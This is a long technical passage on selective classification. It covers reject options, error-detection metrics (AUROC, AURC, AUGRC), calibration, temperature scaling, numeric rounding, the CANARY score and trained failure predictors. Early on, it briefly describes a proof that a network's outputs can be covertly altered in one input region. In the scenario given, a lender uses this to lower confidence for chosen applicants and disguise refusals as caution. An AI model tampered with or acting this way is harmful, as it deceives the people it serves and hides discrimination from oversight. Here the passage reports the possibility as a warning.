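Label noise and ranking error cause different kinds of missed error. For a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, a good score is close to 0.5, so the system will refuse the digit at any reasonable threshold. Half of these refusals withhold a correct answer, and no score computed from the image alone can avoid this. The 7 errors among the clear digits are even harder to catch. Each clear digit has the same 1% risk, so the system can be sure of stopping all 7 errors only by refusing all 700 digits.

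Suppose a traffic-sign network reads one style of 80 sign as 50, with a softmax output of 0.98, and that 99% of the signs with this appearance are 80s. The image isn't ambiguous, so a classifier with the true probabilities would answer 80 and would not need to refuse. If the developer can't change the network, the best rule refuses the sign, because the network's answer has a 99% chance of being wrong. But the softmax output implies a risk of only 2%, so a threshold of 0.95 accepts the answer. A threshold above 0.98 would refuse it, but it would also refuse every correct answer with a score of 0.98 or less.

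This second kind of error could in principle be flagged, but the network's own score is poorly suited to the task, because nothing about neural networks in general ties that score to the truth. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), includes a proof by Olive Franzese that someone can alter a network to increase its raw outputs by chosen amounts in one region of inputs without changing them elsewhere. Rabanser warns that a lender could use this to lower the confidence for certain applicants, while keeping the predicted labels accurate, and then pass off the refusals as caution.

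A second model may find errors that the first model's score misses. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict an image classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10 this predictor gained little over the softmax score, but on CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars its advantage grew substantially during training. When such a predictor cannot improve on the score, at most the score's ranking is optimal, though Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the classifier itself is effectively optimal. In the digit example, no predictor working from the images could rank errors better than the true class probabilities do, yet refusing by those probabilities still leaves 27 errors at 90% coverage.

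### Zero errors on noise-free data

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) showed in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that, without label noise, a classifier that may refuse to answer can sometimes learn from a finite sample to be right every time it does answer. It answers only where there is agreement among all the rules of a given type that fit all the training data. If the true rule is of this type, it must be among them, so a unanimous answer has to be correct.

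Suppose a classifier uses a single cut-off to label body temperatures as normal or abnormal. If the highest normal reading in the training data is 37.4 °C and the lowest abnormal one is 37.9 °C, the true cut-off lies between them. The classifier refuses to label readings in this range and labels all others. More data narrows the range. With 1,000 random training examples, about 0.2% of new readings would fall inside it on average.

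The guarantee fails if either assumption is wrong. If someone has mistakenly labelled a reading of 39 °C as normal, no cut-off fits all the data and the method has no rules left to compare. The problem is worse if very low temperatures are also abnormal but are missing from the training data. Every rule with a single cut-off then labels 34 °C as normal, and because the rules all agree, the classifier accepts the wrong answer.

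For noisy data, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* aims only to match the performance of the best rule of the given type. Under a technical condition on the errors, a classifier that may refuse can do this, and the share of inputs it refuses shrinks as the training data grow. The method is hard to compute because it requires finding the rule with the fewest training errors. The classifier can also repeat the best rule's mistakes. If the best single cut-off labels 34 °C as normal, matching that rule does not prevent the error.

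## How a reject option is measured

To measure a reject option, a tester runs the classifier on labelled inputs and checks whether each output was right and whether the system accepted it. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, and its threshold rejects 1,000 outputs, of which 150 are errors. That gives four counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 8,950 | 850 | 9,800 |
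| **Wrong** | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| **Total** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

### Measures at one threshold

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of all inputs that get an answer | 9,000 / 10,000 | 90% |
| Selective risk | share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 50 / 9,000 | 0.56% |
| Generalized risk | share of all inputs that end as accepted errors | 50 / 10,000 | 0.5% |
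| Detection rate | share of the errors that the system rejects | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | share of the correct outputs that the system rejects | 850 / 9,800 | 8.7% |

Selective risk divides the 50 errors by the number of accepted inputs, while generalized risk divides the same errors by the number of all inputs, so generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains when each one is useful. Selective risk, P(wrong | accepted), is the relevant measure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. Generalized risk, P(wrong and accepted), is the chance that an input will end as a silent failure, estimated before anyone knows whether the system will accept it.

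The detection rate follows from the generalized risk and the base error rate, which is the error rate without any rejections (here 2%). The system either accepts or rejects each error. If accepted errors make up 0.5% of all inputs, rejected errors make up the other 1.5%, so

detection rate = (base error rate − generalized risk) / base error rate = 1 − generalized risk / base error rate

With the numbers above, this is 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%.

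Rejecting every output would catch every error and bring the generalized risk down to zero. Rejecting a random tenth of the outputs would catch about 20 errors and lower the generalized risk to 1.8%, while the selective risk stayed at 2%. The detection rate and the generalized risk therefore need to be reported with the coverage or the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is also less certain than the size of the test suggests, because it is estimated from only 200 errors. If the inputs are independent, its 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%.

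### AUROC for failures

Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers except the base error rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the failure AUROC. The failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Suppose the score in the example has an AUROC of 0.90.

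Jaeger and colleagues objected that AUROC can be higher for a worse classifier, because it measures only the ranking. Suppose a new training method makes the example classifier wrong on another 200 inputs, all of which score below every correct output. If the AUROC for the original 200 errors is still 0.90, the AUROC for all 400 errors is the average of 0.90 and 1, or 0.95.

The detection rate can mislead in the same way. If the system still rejects 1,000 outputs, it catches the 200 new errors and has 800 rejections left for the rest. If those 800 include 140 of the original errors, the detection rate is now 340/400, or 85%, and the false-alarm rate drops to 6.9%. But the system accepts 60 errors, ten more than before. Jaeger and colleagues note that reporting accuracy next to AUROC would reveal the problem, but that ranking methods by a single number would then require deciding how to weigh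 the two.

### AURC and its excess over the optimum

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) combines accuracy and ranking. The tester sorts the N outputs from most to least confident, computes the error rate R_k among the first k, and averages over every k:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

Franc and colleagues interpret this average as an estimate of the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

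Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero because of the perfect-ordering bound. For accuracy a and a large test set, the best possible AURC is (1 − a) + a ln a, which is about 0.0002 at 98% accuracy. A random ranking gives about 0.02, the base error rate. Subtracting the best possible value from a ranking's AURC gives its excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this equals the area of their selective-classification gap, so the gap areas for the Gemma models above are excess AURCs.

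Excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy, even though the subtraction was meant to leave only the quality of the ranking. A random ranking has an excess AURC of about 0.020 at 98% accuracy and 0.095 at 90%, although it is equally uninformative in both cases.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues proposed averaging the generalized risk instead. The result is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which they show depends only on accuracy and the failure AUROC:

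AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

In the example, AUGRC is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02² = 0.00196 + 0.0002 = 0.00216. This means that about 22 of every 10,000 inputs are silent failures, averaged over all coverages. A perfect ranking would give 2 and a random one 100. For the retrained classifier with 400 errors, AUGRC rises to 0.00272. AUGRC therefore correctly ranks that classifier as worse, although AUROC ranked it as better.

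AUGRC is also the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, the first is an error and has the higher score. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both outputs are errors, or that only one is an error and it has a higher score than the correct output, but that probability is twice the value their formula gives.

AURC and AUGRC differ in how much they penalize an error at each position in the ranking. The system accepts an error at position t whenever it accepts at least t outputs. Among k accepted outputs, one error adds 1/k to the selective risk, which is a lot when k is small. It adds the same 1/N to the generalized risk whatever k is. With 10,000 outputs, a single error adds the following amounts, in millionths:

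| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 979 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 69 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 11 | 10 |

Moving one of the 200 errors in a perfect ranking to the top would increase AURC almost sixfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0012, but AUGRC by only half, from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

### Five requirements

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that averages over thresholds:

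| Requirement | Meaning | Measures that fail it, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | It reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. | AUROC |
| Monotonicity | Improving either one while the other stays fixed improves the result. | AUROC, AURC, excess AURC |
| Ranking interpretability | The penalty for a bad ranking depends on how many swaps would put it right. | AURC, excess AURC |
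| Score flexibility | It works with any confidence score. | Log-likelihood and Brier score, which need class probabilities |
| Error flexibility | It works with other measures of error besides right or wrong. | AUROC, excess AURC |

They illustrate the monotonicity problem with rankings of 20 predictions, but ten are enough:

| Ranking | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
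|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

C comes from a less accurate classifier than A and has a lower AUROC, but its AURC is better because the confident error at the top of A raises A's selective risk at every low coverage.

This also happened on real images. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the Deep Gamblers confidence output with the entropy (a measure of spread) of class probabilities averaged over many runs with parts of the network switched off. Deep Gamblers had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but the entropy score had the better AURC. A handful of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused this, four of them among the most confident 27% of outputs. For both methods, the images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled,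 so a few bad labels may determine which method has the better AURC.

The team ranked 13 confidence scores on the ordinary test images of the six FD-Shifts datasets to find out how often the choice of measure affects the ranking. They resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

The rankings change less on the original test sets, without resampling. The top three changed on three of the six datasets, and on all six the score that came first under AURC also came first, or tied for first, under AUGRC. Many of the scores were also nearly tied. On the house-number images, ten of the 13 had AUGRCs within 0.0002 of each other. The choice of measure can still move an individual method several places. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers' confidence output rose from eighth to third.

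### Arguments for keeping AURC

Some researchers have continued to use AURC since Traub and colleagues' paper. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, chose the excess AURC to evaluate detectors of malicious Android apps. They object that AUGRC gives less weight to risk at low coverage, and that two scores with the same AUROC can differ in how many errors they rate with high confidence. In their tests, the two measures ranked the detectors similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

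Their objection has merit because the monotonicity requirement depends on what counts as a better ranking. Traub and colleagues count swaps, so A and B in the table above are equally good. A developer who plans to accept only the most confident 40% of outputs would prefer B, because only A accepts an error at that coverage. AURC does satisfy a different kind of monotonicity, since a system with lower selective risk than another at every coverage also has a lower AURC. The anomalies Traub and colleagues describe can arise only when the two systems' risk-coverage curves cross, in which case the better system depends on the coverage.

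The case for AUGRC is stronger when the most confident errors come from bad labels, or when the test set is small. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that, with unlimited data, AURC is the average of each output's loss multiplied by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with the same or lower confidence. This weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit towards the top. In AUGRC, the weight is G itself, which never exceeds 1.

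An output's rank in a finite test set only approximates its rank among all possible outputs, and this matters most near the top, where the weight changes fastest. Zhou and colleagues derived the mean squared error of the estimated weight, which for 1,000 outputs is about 0.001 in the middle of the ranking and about 1.6 at the very top. They proved that the usual AURC estimate is generally biased but converges to the true value as the test set size n grows, with an error that shrinks roughly like √(ln n / n). In their experiments, the estimate improved steadily with more data. SELE, a simpler substitute that Franc and colleagues had proposed, did not always improve and was often well below the true AURC.

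Neither measure accounts for some errors being more harmful than others. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, show that two systems with the same accuracy and the same order of errors get the same AURC even if one makes far more harmful mistakes. They say AUGRC only partly solves this. It allows other error functions, but Traub and colleagues tested it on ordinary classification.

In one scoring scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. Answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). This threshold is 73% when an error loses 10 points and 97% when it loses 100, so a single threshold cannot be right for all inputs.

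Lei and colleagues compared 20 language models using a score based on these costs. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but scored 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. This is weak evidence that the difference in costs matters in practice, because half of the questions had no proper answer and the three models differed in how many of those they refused. The costs came from language models' judgments of which failures would be worst, and humans checked a selected sample.

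### Ties, ranges and labels

Published values of the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) are often hard to compare because researchers calculate it differently. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders of outputs with tied scores, so their order in the file has no effect. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range it used, which makes its values slightly larger than the usual ones. It also cautions that pooling results from several separately trained models can give an AURC noticeably different from the average of their individual AURCs.

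*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tried to reproduce an earlier result, could not determine the coverage range used for the original AURC. Two signals had the same AURC of 0.311, which would make sense if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. But a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 over that range, while the original paper gave 0.068. The reproduction therefore computed the area both ways.

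Comparing classifiers by an average over thresholds also takes a lot of labelled data. When two classifiers give the same answer to an input, its correct label has no effect on which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the better AUGRC, because one may be more confident in that answer than the other. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels a tester has to read before the remaining ones can no longer change the winner. In ten comparisons of confidence scores for image classifiers, finding the score with the lowest AUGRC took 68–91% of 10,000 labels. Finding one whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the lowest still took 50–67%. Kuboyama also found that two common ways of calculating the area can produce different winners.

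### One operating point

A deployed system uses one threshold at a time, and an average over all thresholds can be a poor estimate of the risk at that threshold. In the 10,000-input example, the AUGRC of 0.00216 corresponds to an average of about 22 silent failures, but there are 50 at 90% coverage. The average is lower because it includes thresholds at which the system answers very few inputs and so makes very few silent failures.

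The average can also hide which of two scores is better for a particular use. Rankings A and B have the same AUGRC, but at 90% coverage one error is accepted with A and two with B. At 40% coverage, one is accepted with A and none with B. B has a much better AURC, but a developer who needs 90% coverage would do better with A. About three-quarters of A's AURC comes from coverages of 50% or less, which that developer would never use.

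*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a medical safety experiment that mainly measured the share of critical cases that the classifier missed among those it accepted. One rejection policy did better at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80%, so it had a good average across coverage levels but was the wrong choice for a system operating at 80%.

Traub and colleagues recommend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods, and measures such as selective risk for an application with a fixed threshold. If only some coverages are relevant, they suggest a partial AUGRC over that range. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside its AUROC and AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, also reports how much coverage remains under a given risk limit.

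Herzog and colleagues also tested the malware detectors at a working threshold, which they set each month to reject a fixed number of apps based on how many an analyst could review. They then calculated the F1 score on the accepted apps, which combines the share of malware the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. For most of the detectors, rejecting the least confident outputs lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps.

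## Confidence scores taken from the model itself

The cheapest confidence scores use numbers that the classifier computes anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest softmax output as the baseline that other methods should beat. They split each test set into correct and wrong answers and measured how well this one number separated them:

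| Test data | Error rate | AUROC | Average softmax output on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Small pictures, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |

The last column shows that the softmax output is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. On the digits, wrong answers had an average output of 0.86, and images of random noise got 0.91. Correct answers usually scored higher still, so the output ranked answers well even though its values were misleading as probabilities.

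### Margin, entropy and raw numbers

Several other scores use the same outputs. The margin is the largest softmax output minus the second largest. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over all labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence. Logit-based scores use the logits, which are the model's raw outputs before softmax. The simplest of these scores is the largest logit.

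These scores can disagree about which of two answers to trust:

| | Input A | Input B | More trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 4, 3, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 | |
| Softmax outputs | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.15, 0.15 | |
| Largest softmax output | 0.72 | 0.69 | A |
| Margin | 0.46 | 0.54 | B |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.83 | A |
| Largest raw number | 4 | 1.5 | A |

Input A has one serious rival label, while input B has two weak ones. The margin measures only the gap between the top label and its strongest rival, so it is larger for B. When there are only two labels, the largest output, the margin and the entropy always rank inputs in the same order.

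Entropy adds little in practice. In the FD-Shifts benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues got almost the same AURC from entropy as from softmax on ordinary test images. The main exception was the convolutional network on CIFAR-100, where entropy was worse (77.0 against 70.2, multiplied by 1,000). The largest logit did worse than softmax more often than entropy did. On CIFAR-100, its AURC was 87.6 with the convolutional network and 23.5 with the transformer, compared with 70.2 and 14.2 for softmax. One likely reason is that the largest logit, like the energy score, does not fall when another label also has a high logit.

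### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Answers are sorted into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the answers.

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.95. Its identical scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to reject. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and it gives 0.6 to every correct answer and 0.4 to every wrong one. Its calibration error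 is 0.4, but rejecting answers that score below 0.5 removes all its mistakes.

Galil and colleagues prefer B for an investor, who can skip any stock. A system that has to answer most of its inputs would do better with A, which also has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.23).

The two properties have no fixed relation in real classifiers either. Galil and colleagues tested 523 published classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Overall, better ranking went moderately with better calibration (a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and calibration error). Among 28 networks of one type, XCiT, better ranking went with worse calibration (a correlation of 0.76).

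Rejection at a fixed coverage depends only on how the confidence scores rank the inputs. A system that must answer 90% of its inputs refuses the 10% with the lowest scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score, such as squaring it, leaves the same inputs in that 10%, so the system catches the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that recalibrating scores in this way cannot reduce ranking error, one of the five terms in their decomposition.

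The function must be strictly increasing, because otherwise it creates ties. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all scores in an interval with a single value, and the system chooses among the tied answers at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for this reason. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to the scores, can also create ties because the curve usually has flat steps, although Rabanser and Papernot treat it as harmless.

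Calibration matters if a developer uses Chow's rule to compute the threshold from the penalties for errors and abstentions, because overconfident scores would make the system accept too many answers. Developers who choose the threshold using labelled data don't need calibrated scores.

### Temperature scaling

The most common calibration method for neural networks divides every raw number by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax:

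p_j = exp(z_j / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_k / T))

The developer fits the temperature, T, on labelled data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The predicted label stays the same because the temperature doesn't change which raw number is largest.

It may seem that dividing everything by the same number should also preserve the order of inputs by confidence. With three or more labels it may not. These are the largest softmax outputs for the two inputs above:

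| Temperature | Input A | Input B | More trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.91 | B |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | A |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.51 | A |

At a low temperature, the order depends mostly on the gap between the two largest raw numbers, so B gets the higher confidence (its gap is 1.5, and A's is 1). At a high temperature, the order depends on how far the largest raw number is above the average of all of them. With two labels, the output depends only on the gap between the two raw numbers, so no temperature can change the order.

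Researchers disagree about whether this reordering is useful. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, often considerably. The gains were mostly in classifiers with a fitted temperature below 1, while the ranking tended to get worse in those with a temperature above 1.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, came to the opposite conclusion, that calibration methods are mostly useless or harmful for detecting errors. They included temperature scaling in this verdict, but many of their experiments were on methods that calibrate a network during training. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct label slightly below 1, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. For one network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

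| Training | AUROC | Errors accepted when 95% of correct answers are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 45.9% |

Zhu and colleagues explain the lower AUROCs by saying that such methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy but make correct and wrong answers harder to separate. The results in the last column count less against these methods. On CIFAR-10, mixup led to fewer accepted errors than ordinary training at this threshold with all four network designs, although some of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Mixup's lower AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, where it leaves more errors among the most confident answers. Mixup may have been the better choice for a system with high coverage.

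Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can reorder inputs but say that the effect is inherently limited, which fits their CIFAR-100 results described earlier.

The fitted temperature may explain much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident. Calibrating an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, the range in which Galil and colleagues also saw the ranking deteriorate. A developer could avoid the conflict by using one temperature for calibration and another, chosen to minimize AURC on labelled data, for ranking.

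Logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva studied in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023), changes the order more directly. It divides the raw numbers by their norm, a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the score. With the ordinary Euclidean norm, input A gets 4/√(4² + 3² + 0²) = 0.8 and input B gets 1.5/1.5 = 1, so B now ranks higher. Doubling all the raw numbers would not change either score, but adding a constant to them would, even though it has no effect on softmax. The developer therefore also has to fix a zero point, for example by subtracting the average first.

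### Flat minima and ensembles

Changing how a network is trained can also improve the ranking. Training ends at parameter values where the network's loss is low. These values are a flat minimum if small changes to them barely raise the loss, and a sharp minimum if small changes raise it a lot. Zhu and colleagues argue that flat minima should help with error detection. Slight parameter changes flip an answer that scores only just above the runner-up, so a network at a flat minimum must score its correct answers well above the alternatives.

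This argument explains why correct answers should have high confidence, but not why wrong ones should have low confidence, since a wrong answer can also have a wide lead. The support for low confidence on wrong answers is experimental. On CIFAR-10, a combination of two flat-minimum techniques detected errors better than CRL, a leading method that trains confidence to follow how often the network got each example right during training. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), adds a theoretical analysis and reports that flat minima greatly reduce confidence on errors while maintaining it on correct answers.

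Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a transformer trained with a flat-minimum method called sharpness-aware minimization. But EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached 95% accuracy on its accepted answers at any coverage, while the transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. The training method may have contributed, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to credit it alone. Among the training methods that Galil and colleagues compared on matched networks, distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's outputs, helped most.

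An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, like the traffic-sign committee described earlier. Averaging lowers the score of an answer when the networks disagree on it, even if each is confident. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) found in *What classifiers know what they don't?* that ensembles were one of the two best options on an ImageNet-scale test, and ensembles also did best in Rabanser and Papernot's comparison. However, they take more computation than a single network because every network has to run on every input.

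Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network as described earlier, needs only one network, but the evidence on it is mixed. Galil and colleagues found that it consistently lowered AUROC on ImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues found that it improved the convolutional network's AURC on the ordinary test images of all six collections. Part of the difference may be that averaging many runs can make the classifier more accurate, which improves AURC but does not by itself raise AUROC.

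### Rounding

A softmax score can also rank badly because of the way computers store numbers. Jaeger and colleagues noticed this when they saved raw numbers in a 16-bit format to free up disk space and the ranking became much worse. Going back to the standard 32-bit format did not fully solve the problem. For their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Precision | Outputs rounded to exactly 1 | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
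|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 0.693 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 0.859 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 0.949 | 0.95 |

When one label's logit is far above the rest, its softmax output is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. With two labels, this happens at a lead of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit. In 32-bit, an error with a lead of 18 therefore gets the same score as a much safer answer with a lead of 30.

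The rounding problem mainly affects accurate, highly confident networks. On BREEDS, 64-bit precision raised the transformer's AUROC from 0.889 to 0.944, while the convolutional networks gained almost nothing on any dataset. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either converting the raw numbers to 64-bit or applying temperature scaling before softmax. The temperature must be above 1, because a temperature below 1 widens the gap between the largest number and the rest, which causes more rounding.

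A 0.09 gain in AUROC from changing the number format is larger than most gains reported for new confidence scores. A new method may outperform 32-bit softmax on a vision transformer only because the softmax scores were rounded and its own were not.

### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, look for information that softmax leaves out. Before computing the raw numbers, a network summarizes the image in a list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 of them. For any image, the softmax score rises fastest in one direction in this 768-dimensional space, called the gradient. The other 767 dimensions are at right angles to the gradient, and small changes in them leave the score almost unchanged.

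That number is less serious than it sounds, because any smooth single-number score, including Shin and Kim's own, has only one gradient at each point. They acknowledge that the argument shows only where extra information could be, and they use experiments to test whether it helps.

Their method, CANARY, works on an already trained network in four steps:

1. **Residual.** It takes the features of training images that the network classified correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes those directions from the features of the new image. For ViT-B/16, 256 dimensions remain.
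2. **Distance within the predicted class.** If the network's answer is "spaniel", CANARY compares the new residual with those of the correctly classified training spaniels and measures the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. **Percentile scaling.** It converts the distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. It converts the softmax score in a similar way to s_m, so that both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and higher means more typical of correct answers.
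4. **Fusion.** It combines the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r. The weight w is chosen on ordinary validation images.

Suppose one image has s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.02, and another has s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.5. Softmax alone ranks the first image higher. With w = 0.7, CANARY scores the first image −1.53 and the second −1.05, reversing the order because the first image is very unlike others of its predicted class. With w = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −1.18, so the first image still ranks higher, as it does with softmax alone.

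Shin and Kim tested each of five networks on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, giving 385 comparisons between CANARY and softmax. CANARY's excess AURC was equal or better in 382 of them, and the three losses were negligible. Its AUROC was equal or better in 379 and never more than 0.0002 worse. CANARY was much more consistent than SIRC, described earlier, whose best version matched or beat softmax in 289 comparisons and lost up to 0.039 in AUROC.

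The count of 382 is less impressive than it looks. For each network, 75 of the 77 tests are artificial corruptions, 15 types at five strengths, so the results are closely related to one another. None of the 385 comparisons uses ordinary ImageNet images, so the count says little about errors on familiar inputs. The gains were also small, especially where softmax already ranked well:

| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Weight w | AUROC, shifted images: softmax → CANARY | Silent failures per 1,000 inputs: softmax → CANARY |
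|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.854 → 0.855 | 98.2 → 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.853 → 0.858 | 96.1 → 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.832 → 0.841 | 155.3 → 153.3 |

The last column gives results on the shifted images as AUGRC, which averages over all coverages. Even with EfficientNet-B4, CANARY prevented only about two silent failures per 1,000 inputs. It helped more on some natural shifts. With the Swin-B network, it raised AUROC from 0.820 to 0.839 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the usual classes.

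CANARY adds more when softmax is worse at ranking a network's ordinary answers, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. Evidence from two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training supports it. On shifted images, CANARY raised AUROC by 0.0008 for the version with the better softmax ranking and by 0.0042 for the other. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit in advance from ordinary validation images.

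The first step, removing the main directions of variation, seems to matter less than Shin and Kim suggest. They argue that a score overlaps with softmax unless it removes these directions, but with Swin-B, where the gains were large, skipping this step changed the combined score's AUROC by less than 0.001. The useful information apparently comes from comparing an image with its predicted class, and removing directions mainly saves memory and computation.

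### Confident, systematic errors

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. No score computed from the network alone can be guaranteed to catch such errors, because a right and a wrong answer with the same features also have the same logits and softmax outputs, and therefore the same score.

Suppose the people who labelled a set of traffic-sign photographs mistook one old style of 80 speed-limit sign for a 50. A network trained on these labels will read such signs as 50 with high confidence. An ensemble doesn't help, because all its members learned from the same labels. CANARY's distance will be small, because the mislabelled signs are among the examples of the 50 sign that it treats as correctly classified and uses for comparison.

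Such errors can also occur when the score is well calibrated. If 100 of 10,000 answers scored at 0.99 are wrong, the score is perfectly calibrated, even if all 100 errors involve the same style of sign. A high AUROC can also hide these errors because it describes errors on average, and if the test labels contain the same mistake, the misread signs count as correct. Finding these errors requires information from outside the network, such as corrected labels or a second sensor.

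## Failure predictors trained on past errors

A failure predictor learns from labelled examples to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. It can be a separate model or an extra output of the same one. Because it is trained with the correct answers, it can learn patterns in the errors that a softmax score misses. The idea is older than deep learning, and Blatz and colleagues used a similar method for machine translation in 2004, as Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) mention in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*.

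### ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues object that the largest softmax output is often high for wrong answers, because it is by definition the largest. They propose the true-class probability instead, which is the softmax output for the correct label. The two are equal when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the true-class probability is lower, often much lower. Suppose a classifier knows three speed limits:

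| Sign | Output for 50 | Output for 60 | Output for 80 | Largest output | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, read as 50 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50, read as 50 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
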